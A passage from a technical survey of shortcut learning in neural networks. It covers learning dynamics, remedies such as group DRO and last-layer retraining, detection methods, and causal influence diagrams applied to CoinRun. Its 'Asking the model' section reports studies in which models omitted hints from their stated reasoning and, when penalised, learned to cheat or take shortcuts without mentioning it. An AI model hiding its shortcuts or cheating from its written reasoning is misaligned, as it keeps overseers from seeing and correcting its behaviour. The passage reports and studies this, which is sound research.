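This is about 0.40 for 10% exceptions, 0.09 for 1% and 0.014 for 0.1%. So a network may need several times as long to learn the intended rule when exceptions are ten times rarer. In the simulations with enough exceptions, the network eventually learned XOR but did not forget the spurious cue. Some units handled XOR and others handled the cue.

Cross-entropy is probably not the whole cause. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study infinitely wide linear networks trained on Gaussian clusters, where the largest clusters have the spurious cue in common. The kernel of such a network splits what it learns into independent parts, called eigenfunctions. The error in each part shrinks as e^(−ηλ*t*), where *t* is training time, η is the learning rate and λ is the part's eigenvalue. Directions that point to large clusters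 have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them first.

They keep an advantage after training has finished. With squared-error loss and clusters centred in perpendicular directions, the final weight on the direction of cluster *k* is

*w*ₖ = π*m* / (*v* + π*m*²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, *m* is its distance from the origin and *v* is the average variance within clusters. Take two clusters with shares of 95% and 5%, both at distance 1. If *v* is 0.1, the larger cluster gets 2.7 times the weight of the smaller. If *v* is 0.001, the weights are almost equal. On this account, the scatter within each group lets the majority dominate, which may be why it is hard to learn from a few varied exceptions.

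The bias remains with squared error, which doesn't have the fading influence described by Pezeshki and colleagues. Lim and colleagues also tested their idea on ResNet-18 with real photographs, where labels based on the shortcut matched the network's leading eigenfunctions better than the true labels did. However, some agreement was to be expected because they had chosen those shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions.

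### Adding exceptions, or making them count

If training favours whichever cue is stronger, simpler or more common, a developer can try changing the data so that the spurious cue fails more often. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of levels was enough. The two-cue example shows why a few exceptions can work but may take a long time.

Suppose the spurious cue is reversed in 1% of training examples. Now the only weights that give no error are 1 on the intended cue and 0 on the spurious one. Gradient descent still soon reaches weights of about 0.1 and 0.3, as before, and then moves toward the intended rule about 280 times more slowly. If a developer stopped training early, the model would rely on the spurious cue, much as the Waterbirds network did after one pass through its data. If the cue were reversed in half the examples, it would carry no information about the label, and its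 weight would stay at zero.

Reweighting imitates that second case without new data. In Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land would count about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. The method that Sagawa and colleagues developed, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), adjusts the emphasis during training. Instead of the average loss, it minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

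minimise over the weights: max over groups *g* of (average loss in *g*)

Group DRO can fail when a large network memorises its training data. The standard Waterbirds network had memorised even the exceptions, so its training loss was already low in all four groups and group DRO had little left to correct. The method therefore needs regularization, which limits how closely a network fits its training data.

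Pezeshki and colleagues compared group DRO with their own remedy, which penalises large outputs so that examples keep influencing training after the network can classify them. They trained networks on CelebA, a collection of 162,000 celebrity photographs, to tell blond hair from dark. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training pictures, so gender is a spurious cue for hair colour.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
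|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.6% | 40.4% |
| Penalty on large outputs | 91.6% | 83.2% |
| Group DRO | 91.8% | 87.8% |

Both methods more than doubled worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy by about three points. Group DRO needs a label for the spurious cue on every training picture, so someone must already know what the cue is. The penalty doesn't need these labels, but the version used here has four settings to tune. Lim and colleagues also show that in a linear network, making the penalty very strong leads to the same decision boundary as squared error, which still favours the shortcut.

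Other methods guess which examples are the exceptions. *Just Train Twice* trains one network, assumes that the examples it gets wrong are mostly exceptions, and gives them more weight when training a second network. That assumption requires the first network to learn the spurious cue before the intended one. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that nobody had justified the assumption theoretically. Their result supports it for XOR, but only when the spurious cue is much simpler than the intended rule.

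### Retraining the last layer

A classifier's last layer gives each feature computed by earlier layers a weight for each class. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that ordinary training already produces features for both the object and the background, and that only the final weighting is wrong. They therefore train a network as usual, then freeze the earlier layers and fit a new last layer on a small data set in which each combination of object and background is equally common.

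If this works, the network's features still encode the background, but its predictions no longer use it. The method also takes little compute, because the second stage fits only a linear classifier. As *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) notes, that stage needs a data set free of the spurious correlation, so practitioners must still know the cue in advance.

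The argument also depends on the last layer containing the needed features. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network can discard important information before that layer. They retrained a classifier on features selected from all the layers and report significantly higher worst-group accuracy than with last-layer features alone on several standard benchmarks.

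The theories differ on how much of the intended cue can be recovered by retraining the last layer. In the theorem by Shah and colleagues, the hidden units never develop a response to the more complex cue, so a new last layer would have very little to use. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with frequent exceptions, separate units learn the two rules, so a new last layer can draw on the intended one. Retraining the last layer may therefore work best when the network has already partly learned the intended cue during standard training.

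### Comparing training environments

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs training data from at least two environments, such as two hospitals, with the spurious cue more reliable in some than in others. It favours rules that work equally well in all of them. For example, if colour predicts the answer 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in another, IRM disfavours a rule based on colour.

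Those are the figures in Colored MNIST, a standard test in which a network has to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so predictions based on shape can be correct at most 75% of the time. Predictions based on colour are correct more often than that in both training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. This is a structural failure in the sense of D'Amour and colleagues, since getting the best score on the training data requires using colour.

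In the comparison by Pezeshki and colleagues, standard training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test and IRM reached 67.1%. A network given only grey digits reached 73.0%. On the training data, standard training reached 91.1% and IRM 70.5%, so a developer who compared the two methods on data similar to the training data would have chosen standard training, the worse method on the test.

The network trained with a penalty on large outputs reached 68.4% without using separate environments, but it still used colour, unlike the IRM network. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the misleading colour, the penalised network scored 9.4%, the same as the standard one, while the IRM network scored 49.6%, about what guessing would give. The penalty made the network less confident in colour, so shape could override it.

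These scores are optimistic because, as Pezeshki and colleagues warn, the task allows every method's settings to be chosen using the test environment, where the colour cue is reversed. Someone who had such data in practice would already have found the shortcut and could train on that data.

### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

Li and colleagues, who measured the effect of the carton watermark, also found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that suppressing one shortcut can increase a network's reliance on another. A method that corrects for backgrounds, for example, does not necessarily correct for watermarks.

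A third cue in the small network shows how this can happen. Let the intended cue be *y* and let two spurious cues be 3*y* and 2*y*. Starting from zero, gradient descent gives them shares of the output in proportion to their squares:

| Cue | Share with all three | Share after removing the strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Intended cue, *y* | 7% | 20% |
| Spurious cue, 2*y* | 29% | 80% |
| Spurious cue, 3*y* | 64% | — |

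Removing the strongest cue nearly triples the share of the output that each of the other two cues supplies. The network relies more on the intended cue, but the remaining spurious cue now supplies 80% of the output, more than the strongest cue did. In a test that reversed only the strongest cue, the removal would look completely successful.

### Larger models and more data

More data helps if it includes more exceptions. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, trained classifiers on random subsets of Waterbirds. As the subsets shrank, average accuracy stayed high but worst-group accuracy dropped substantially. A smaller random subset has about the same proportion of exceptions, but fewer of them. A random tenth of the training set would contain only about six waterbirds on land, too few for a network to learn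 what such birds have in common.

Which examples a developer keeps can matter as much as how many. Dharmasiri and colleagues compared ways of picking a small, informative subset on ten data sets with known spurious cues. On Waterbirds, subsets of the same size gave similar average accuracies but very different worst-group accuracies. Many selection methods rank examples by how hard they were for a first network, and two of the three such rankings tested identified exceptions to the spurious cue well above chance in all five data sets examined. Keeping the easy examples would then remove the pictures that contradict the shortcut. Keeping the hard ones can make a subset less biased, but networks trained on those subsets were not reliably more robust.

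Sheer quantity is less helpful when new data repeat the old pairing, as CLIP's reliance on the carton watermark showed.

Evidence on the effect of model size is mixed. In the linear control problem, Song and colleagues found that adding layers or widening them narrowed the gap between performance on training levels and on new ones, even though neither change expanded the set of policies the network could represent. When they showed three convolutional networks only the level-specific part of the picture, the smallest could memorise 30 levels, while the largest could not memorise two. Hermann and colleagues, by contrast, found that deeper networks relied more on the stronger cue. Depth may help when the spurious cue differs in every level, as in Song and colleagues' tests, and hurt when one spurious cue stays the same throughout training.

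Making a network wider does not remove the problem in theory either. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem covers networks of widely varying width, and training settles on the spurious cue in all of them if exceptions are rare enough. A larger model's results can also still depend on chance differences between training runs. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a bigger image network 30 times, starting from the same copy trained on a much larger collection of pictures. Its accuracy on ordinary test pictures was 86.2%, far higher than ResNet-50's, and varied by only 0.1 points between runs. On pictures with altered contrast, its accuracy varied by 1.9 points, more than twice as much as ResNet-50's.

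## Testing which cues a trained network uses

Some tests show only that a cue could produce a good score, and others show that a network contains information about a variable. Only changing the variable can show that the network uses it, but the other tests are often easier to run and help researchers choose which variables to change.

### Hiding part of the input

A partial-input test removes something that should be essential to the task and trains a classifier on what remains. If the classifier still does well, the remaining input contains a cue to the answer.

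The best-known examples come from natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open. The model should need both sentences to decide. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the second sentences only, and it still got 67% right on SNLI, a collection of more than half a million pairs. Always giving the most common answer would get 34% right. On MultiNLI (MNLI), a more varied collection, the classifier got 52–54% right, compared with 35% for the most common answer.

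The cues came from the way people wrote the sentences. Paid workers read a sentence and wrote three more to go with it, one true, one false and one that could be either. For the false one they often used a negative such as "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping. For the true one they often replaced details with general words such as "animal" and "outdoors". The example in their instructions used very similar words, which may have given them the idea.

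In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. Their classifier did better than always guessing the most common answer on six of them. Four of the ten results are below.

| Dataset | Most common answer | Second sentence only | Best published model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 69.0% | 89.3% |
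| SPR | 65.4% | 86.6% | 80.6% |
| SciTail | 60.0% | 66.6% | 77.3% |
| SICK | 56.9% | 56.9% | 84.6% |

On SPR, the classifier beat every published model that read both sentences. Some of its accuracy may come from legitimate knowledge of the world. For example, one of SPR's second sentences is that a judge was aware of a dismissal, which is likely to be true regardless of the first sentence.

A partial-input test can show that a dataset has cues to the answer in one sentence of each pair, but a model that sees both sentences may still use both. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on SNLI pairs that a simple model had classified correctly, probably by using such cues in most cases. They rewrote the first sentence of 300 pairs so that the right answer changed. A model that ignored the first sentence would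 have kept its old answer every time. A RoBERTa model trained on both sentences got about 73% of the new answers right, so it was using the first sentence. It did worst, at 42%, when the answer changed from undecided to true.

A dataset can contain trivial patterns even if a model given only part of each input performs poorly on it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) points out that some of these patterns are visible only in the full input. For example, a word in the first sentence and a word in the second might predict the answer together, although neither does so alone.

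Two systems can get the same score by using different rules. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines tests in which a language model reads the log of an AI agent's failed task and has to find the step that went wrong. On one set of 163 failures, GPT-4.1 read the log up to each step, while a word-based classifier read one step at a time. Each was right on 82 failures, but only 36 of these were the same, so GPT-4.1 must have used something the classifier lacked.

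### Probes and erasure

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a variable from the values inside a trained network. A successful probe shows that the network represents the variable, but the network may not use it. For instance, Gerigk and colleagues trained robot models to stop following the camera angle, but the models still contained enough information to identify the task from the picture.

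*Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes a way to go further, which is to erase the variable from the network's internal values and see whether its behaviour changes. A linear probe looks for a variable along one direction in these values. If *h* is the list of values and *w* is the probe's direction, with length 1, the component along *w* can be subtracted:

*h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h*)*w*

For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *w* is (1, 0), then *h*′ is (0, 4), and the probe can no longer distinguish between inputs. Other directions may still carry the variable, so the researchers train a new probe and repeat the step until no linear probe does better than guessing. They then pass the resulting vector to the network's output layer. In BERT, they found that how well a probe could recover a property was a poor guide to whether the model needed that property to predict words.

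Erasure can also remove too much, because a direction may carry several kinds of information. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used a related method to erase spurious cues from a BERT model trained on MultiNLI, and its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI questions fell by about 15 percentage points. A large drop after erasure is therefore weak evidence that the model needed that particular variable. A small drop is not conclusive either, because a network can encode a variable in ways that a linear probe misses.

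### Auditing a dataset before training

Developers can look for likely shortcuts before they have a network to test. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a tool for doing this developed at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. It gives two scores to each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year a picture was taken.

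Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the right answer:

utility = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *A*)

Here H(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the answer *Y*, and H(*Y* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute *A* is known. The researchers also adjust the result for chance. As a rough guide, if half the answers are "yes", a yes/no attribute has a utility of 1 if it always matches the answer and about 0.05 if it matches 63% of the time.

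Detectability measures how well a network can recover an attribute, such as a patient's age, from the input. When the disease affects the image, a network might guess the patient's age by recognising a disease of old age. To prevent this, the researchers train separate networks on the healthy and the diseased cases.

They applied G-AUDIT to a collection of 25,331 pictures of skin lesions, some of them cancerous.

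| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year, height and width have the highest scores on both measures. They are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. The researchers had resized every picture to the same dimensions before the test, so the original size must have left other traces in the pictures.

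To estimate how much harm such a shortcut could do, they trained networks on pictures with an added artificial mark that had about the same utility as these attributes. When they reversed the link between the mark and the disease, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was fully visible and the reversal was complete. In a test on hundreds of trained models, an earlier version of the tool, *Data AUDIT* (2023), had reliably identified nearly imperceptible marks that biased them.

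An audit cannot show which of these attributes a particular network will use. A high score is not necessarily a fault, because a real symptom would also score highly on both measures, so an expert has to judge which attributes are legitimate. The audit also covers only recorded attributes. In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, Mathias Unberath, one of the researchers, gave the example of a cancer clinic whose pictures often include a ruler. The records for the skin collection did not list rulers, so G-AUDIT could have detected that cue only indirectly, for example through image size.

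### What heat maps miss

A heat map revealed the horse tag, and the marked pictures in the wolf and husky study helped most students notice the snow. Both successes involved cues that people could recognise once highlighted.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested heat maps on networks with planted shortcuts in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one category. To confirm that a network used the cue, they added it to new pictures that the network had placed in other categories. They kept networks that reclassified more than 85% of these pictures into the cue's category, and compared them with sound networks that reclassified fewer than 10%.

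When the tag was present, the heat maps highlighted it whether or not the network used it. On a dog-breed task, the researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The simplest heat-map method scored 0.71 for the network that used the tag and 0.76 for the one that did not. No method reliably revealed the blur. If a user had only pictures without the tag, the maps gave little sign that anything was wrong.

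The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings for a classifier with a planted shortcut.

| What participants saw | Not warned about possible shortcuts | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
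| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people more doubtful of the classifier, but only those who had been warned and saw scores for named concepts rejected it. Someone has to name the shortcut in advance to produce such scores. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

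Similar problems arise when researchers measure how much each internal feature contributes to an output. Langosco and colleagues did this for CoinRun and found that a coin away from the end of the level generally no longer raised the critic's estimate. Jacob Hilton, who had co-written the original study of that network, agreed that the agent was heading for the end of the level but had several reservations about the measurements:

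- The network had trained on the original CoinRun, while the altered levels came from the slightly different Procgen version. Some of the change could be due to that.
- The researchers had used the altered levels to choose which features to examine. A coin feature that still mattered a little might not have made the selection.
- A smaller contribution could mean that the network detected the coin less strongly, or that it gave the coin less weight afterwards. Hilton expected a mixture of both.
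- Researchers label a feature by looking at the pictures that activate it most. All of these may contain a coin even if the feature mostly responds to something else. One feature's top examples all contained saws, but in play it often responded to platforms without any.

### The response rate

The most direct test is to change one variable and count how often the output changes. For a network *f* and *n* inputs, the response rate for a variable *v* is

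response rate = (number of inputs where *f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x* with only *v* changed)) ÷ *n*

Suppose a classifier labels 200 photographs of cows on grass, then labels them again after an experimenter replaces the grass with sand. If 30 labels change, the response rate for the background is 15%. If 20 of those labels go from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, accuracy drops by only 5 points. A drop in accuracy can therefore understate how much a network uses a variable.

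A response rate of zero doesn't prove that the network ignores the grass. The classifier's confidence might fall from 95% to 60% without changing the label, and the grass might matter more in blurry pictures. The rate also depends on the replacement, since snow might change more labels than sand.

Changing only one thing is the hardest part. Replacing grass with sand also changes the brightness and leaves an edge around the cow. A good control is to paste the same cow onto a different meadow, as Xiao and colleagues did with their Mixed-Same pictures. If that changes 12 labels, pasting may explain about 12 of the 30 changes, which leaves 18, or 9%. Some variables, such as the traces of race in an X-ray, are even harder to isolate.

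A high response rate is a good sign when the cue is one the model is meant to use. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, replaced the first sentence of a language inference pair with one from an unrelated pair. The right answer should then be "undecided", so they counted how often models that had first given another answer changed it. Models trained on RTE, a smaller dataset, did so 97–100% of the time, but those trained on MultiNLI did so only 47–82% of the time. In the remaining cases, the models kept an answer that the new first sentence did not support.

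The same researchers found that partial-input scores do not predict this behaviour well. On the reading test SQuAD 2.0, a model that saw only the questions did very well, yet models that also saw the passages changed their answers at least 97% of the time when given a different passage. A high rate can also be misleading, because a model that only counts the words two sentences share would pass, since unrelated sentences share few words. Random swaps also fail when a dataset covers a narrow range of subjects. In SNLI, many sentences describe a man or a woman doing something, and a check of 50 swapped pairs found that "undecided" was the right answer for only 70%.

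Xu and Gao's study of failed agents shows why controls matter. In 310 of 311 logs from one system, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step because of how the benchmark's developers had inserted the error. Xu and Gao trained two small language models on these logs, and both found the faulty step almost every time, compared with 59% of the time for GPT-4.1. The researchers then added plausible reasoning to the later steps, so that the reasoning no longer stopped at the error.

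| Model | Loss of accuracy after the change |
|---|---|
| 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on the logs (two runs) | 97.7 and 99.0 points |
| 8-billion-parameter model, trained on the logs (two runs) | 35.7 and 30.9 points |
| 8-billion-parameter model, before that training | 4.5 points |
| Word-based classifier that reads each step separately | 9.0 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.2 points |

The word-based classifier can't detect where the reasoning stops, so its loss is a rough measure of how much harm the added text does by itself. The trained models lost far more, which shows that they had been relying on the stopping point. But at most 8.4% of their answers in any run moved to the new stopping point, so an experimenter who checked only whether the answers followed the cue would have concluded that the models hardly used it.

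### Removing features inside a network

Experimenters can also intervene inside a network, which helps when a cue is hard to edit in the input. But a single internal value often responds to several unrelated things. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) use a second network to translate these values into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as words associated with women. The researchers estimate how much each feature affects the output, and a person reads examples of the most important ones and switches off those that should not matter.

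One test used a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In its training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. On data with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, it was right about 62% of the time. Switching off the features that seemed to concern gender raised its accuracy to about 88%, and retraining the classifier without them raised it to 93%, matching a classifier trained on balanced data from the start.

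Removing the features changed the answers, which is evidence that the network used them. The method also needed no biographies of male nurses or female professors for retraining. But a person has to recognise what a feature means and decide whether it is relevant, which is easier for gender than for compression settings. A network may also represent the same cue elsewhere, as the maze network did with the position of the cheese.

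### Automated searches for shortcuts

Several tools from 2026 automate the search for cues a network might be using. One of them, UNMASK, by Ravuru and Srivastava, tests text classifiers. A language model reads training examples and proposes patterns as short programs, such as a check for "never" in the second sentence. UNMASK keeps the patterns that predict an answer in two separate parts of the data. A language model then rewrites examples to remove each pattern without changing the right answer, and UNMASK measures whether the classifier's confidence falls.

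On MultiNLI, the search produced ten patterns. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. Neither model used the pattern in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no", although contradictions were far more likely in pairs that fit it (an odds ratio of 10). The search also found known shortcuts based on negation and shared words. Nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in either model, so these counts don't show what share of them the search found.

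To check for false alarms, Ravuru and Srivastava used film reviews, where words such as "great" are legitimate evidence of a positive review. They tested 13 such patterns in two datasets, and the tool detected no reliance on any of them. This check is weaker than it looks, because a review classifier surely does use such words. The rewriting had to preserve the review's sentiment, so a new word could supply the same evidence as the one it replaced.

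The rewriting left the right answer unchanged in 94 of 100 examples that the researchers checked. But it often removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each one. When the researchers instead removed patterns one at a time from a collection of online comments, the number they found BERT using fell from ten to nine.

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) planted shortcuts in sound recordings so that they could check their results against known shortcuts. They trained five networks on clips in which one kind of sound always came with another, such as applause with laughter. Four of the networks did significantly worse without the accompanying sound, which indicated that they had learned the shortcut.

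The tool silences short stretches of a clip to find which ones matter to the network, has six audio models describe those stretches, and summarises what at least three of the descriptions have in common. It clearly named three of the four shortcuts: laughter, male speech and speaking. For the fourth, wind in recordings of birds, it gave only "continuous sound".

Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but their scoring would not have counted most false alarms. For a network without a planted shortcut, the tool passed if its list included the intended sound, even if the list also included other sounds. The list for the ordinary applause network also included "beep", "explosion" and "crowd noise". The "explosion" was probably mislabeled applause, and the "beep" was probably cut-off music, but crowd noise may be a real cue. An auditor who didn't already know the answer would have had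 to investigate all three.

Achara and colleagues compare heat maps from three image networks. The first is the network being tested, the second predicts a suspected attribute, and the third does the original task but was trained on data where that attribute is balanced. They treat a region as evidence of a shortcut if the first two maps agree there beyond what the third explains. The method then groups pictures with similar patterns, because averaging over all pictures can hide a shortcut that appears in only some of them. Masking regions that the method linked to the real task made the networks much less accurate, which supports that part of the map. But the method needs labels for the suspected attribute, so it can only locate shortcuts that someone already suspects.

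### Asking the model

A much simpler test for language models is to read their stated reasoning and see whether it mentions the cue. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) checked how well this works by asking multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so an honest account would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, but the result agrees with Turpin and colleagues' finding that models didn't mention the "always (A)" pattern. A cue mentioned in a model's reasoning is therefore a useful lead, but the lack of a mention is only weak evidence that the model didn't use the cue.

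Training can make these accounts less informative. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that a model penalised for writing about cheating in its reasoning learned to cheat without saying so. Google reported a similar effect in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), after a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning during a training run. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In both cases the shortcuts are ways of avoiding a task, not cues in the input, so these results don't measure reliance on spurious cues. They do show that developers who penalise a model's written reasoning may lose evidence of its behaviour.

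### Cues that nobody proposes

Each of these methods covers only the cues that a person or a tool can propose or recognise. G-AUDIT needs a recorded attribute, and UNMASK needs a pattern that can be written in a line of code. When Ravuru and Srivastava ran UNMASK's search on one set of human preferences between chatbot replies, none of its 95 candidates predicted which reply people preferred. They note that the data may contain no such cues, or may contain cues that the tool can't express.

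Researchers can test a network in new conditions without first guessing which cue it uses. But the test reveals a shortcut only if the cue stops working in those conditions, and it doesn't identify the cue.

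## Whether a designer's list of observations can be trusted

Designers can't test for a cue they haven't thought of, so they might instead write down what the system can observe and what earns it a score, then reason about which observations a good system would use. Decision analysts have drawn influence diagrams for problems like this since the 1980s, and AI safety researchers have adapted them to predict how trained agents will behave.

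### What the diagrams can establish

A causal influence diagram has nodes for decisions, utilities (the scores the agent tries to maximise) and chance variables (everything else). An arrow from one chance variable to another means that the first causally influences the second. An arrow into a decision is an information link, which means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides and can base the decision on it. Together, the information links formally represent the observation set.

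*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve someone's fitness. The best intake depends on how active the person is, which the program cannot observe. It receives a step count from a fitness tracker and a rough estimate of walking distance based only on that count. The step count is useful, but the distance estimate adds nothing to it.

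*Agent Incentives* (2021) develops this approach further and relies on three definitions:

- An observation *X* is *material* if deleting its information link lowers the best average score that any policy can reach: *V*\*(without the link) < *V*\*(with the link).
- *X* is *nonrequisite* if it carries no further information about any utility the decision can affect, once someone knows the decision and all the other observations. The arrows alone settle this, so it holds whatever the probabilities are.
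- *X* has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it. A policy responds to *X* if setting *X* from outside, and letting the effects spread, would change the decision in at least one situation.

Deleting every nonrequisite link from the diagram gives its minimal reduction, which shows where response incentives are possible. A variable can have a response incentive only if a path of arrows still leads from it to the decision. If there is such a path, some set of probabilities would create the incentive, but the actual probabilities may not.

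If a variable has no response incentive, at least one optimal policy ignores it. Everitt and colleagues claim only that an optimal decision "need not depend on nonrequisite observations". Other optimal policies may depend on the variable, and a trained network may not be optimal. In the fitness example, a program that used the distance estimate instead of the step count might do almost as well, but it would go wrong if the manufacturer changed how the tracker calculates distance.

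In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) call a policy counterfactually fair if changing a protected attribute, such as race, would not change its decisions. They prove that some optimal policy is fair in this sense if and only if the attribute has no response incentive. In one of their examples, a program predicts car accidents from a driver's address and marital status, which has nothing to do with accidents. They conclude that an optimal predictor can ignore marital status, but that unfair treatment based on it remains possible.

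Informal accounts can lose this distinction. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe a Mr Jones who decides whether to water his lawn, knowing the weather forecast and whether his newspaper has arrived. They write that his decision "will not respond" to the newspaper, but the definitions imply only that he has no need to respond to it. In a footnote, they list computing limits and the choice of learning algorithm among other influences on behaviour.

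Everitt and colleagues explain that earlier researchers deleted nonrequisite links mainly to speed up the search for an optimal policy. For that purpose, at least one optimal policy must ignore the observed variable. But predicting what a trained network will do requires knowing about the policy that training produced.

The presence of a response incentive is more informative than its absence. When a variable has a response incentive, every optimal policy responds to it, so a system that ignores it will score below the optimum, though perhaps only slightly.

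### The coin task as a diagram

A very small version of CoinRun shows how much the diagrams leave open. The example is original, not taken from the papers above. A level generator *L* places the end of the level *E* and the coin *C*, each on the left or the right with equal chance. The agent sees both and makes one move. It scores 1 for moving towards the coin and 0 for moving away. The diagram has six arrows:

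*L* → *E*, *L* → *C*, *E* → move, *C* → move, *C* → score, move → score

*E* is nonrequisite. Apart from the agent's own move, its only connection with the score runs back through *L* and then through the coin, which the agent already sees. Deleting the link from *E* to the move leaves no path between them in that direction, so *E* cannot have a response incentive under any probabilities. A designer could easily conclude that the agent will not use the end of the level to choose its move.

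Suppose the generator always puts the coin at the end of the level. In training, the agent then sees only two of the four possible combinations, and an optimal policy can do anything in the other two. Leaving aside policies that act at random, four are optimal:

| Policy | Responds to end | Responds to coin | Score in training | Score when end and coin disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the coin | no | yes | 1 | 1 |
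| Follow the end | yes | no | 1 | 0 |
| Go left unless both are on the right | yes | yes | 1 | 0.5 |
| Go right unless both are on the left | yes | yes | 1 | 0.5 |

Deleting either information link alone doesn't reduce the performance the agent can achieve, because it can follow the other cue, so neither observation is material. Neither has a response incentive, since for each there is an optimal policy that ignores it. *L* does have a response incentive, even though the agent never observes it, because changing *L* moves the end and the coin together, and every optimal policy then reverses its move.

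The theorem and the diagram are both correct here. The end of the level has no response incentive, but an agent that always goes there is still optimal in training. The agents in the real CoinRun experiments generally behaved this way.

Perfect agreement between two cues is common in practice, because a designer can create it with a single line of code. Everitt and colleagues mention a theorem that if a diagram permits two variables to be dependent, almost all probability distributions make them so, and they expect something similar to hold for incentives. "Almost all" has a technical meaning here that excludes exact coincidences, such as a coin that is always at the end.

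Now suppose the generator places the coin independently of the end in 2% of levels. The coin lands on the wrong side in half of these, so the two cues disagree in 1% of levels. Following the end scores 0.99 on average, the two mixed policies score 0.995, and following the coin scores 1. Only following the coin is optimal, so of the two observations only the coin has a response incentive.

The designer wanted this result, but it applies only to a perfectly optimal agent. If training can stop anywhere within 0.01 of the best score, all four policies remain possible. The diagram also doesn't show how small this margin is. *Incentives from a causal perspective* acknowledges that graphical analysis can only distinguish between having an incentive to respond and having none.

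### One node for the whole picture

The real CoinRun agent receives a picture rather than separate inputs for the positions of the coin and the end of the level, so the designer has to decide how to represent the picture in the diagram. The reasoning about this choice is also original.

The designer could draw one node for the picture, with an arrow into it from everything that affects the pixels and one information link from it to the decision. The picture is requisite because it shows the coin, so its link remains in the minimal reduction. Every variable that affects the picture then has a path to the decision, so the diagram permits a response incentive on the coin, the end of the level, the background and any watermark.

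Even a watermark could have a response incentive. Suppose it sometimes covers the coin, and nothing else in the picture shows where the coin is. An optimal agent goes to the coin when it is visible, but has to make the same guess for both positions when it is covered. The watermark therefore changes the agent's move in some levels under any optimal policy.

The alternative is to leave out the picture and draw separate links from the coin and the end, as in the small version. This diagram does rule out an incentive to respond to the end, but it depends on the designer's list. If the picture contains *n* two-valued cues that always agree in training, the number of optimal policies that do not act at random is

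2^(2ⁿ − 2)

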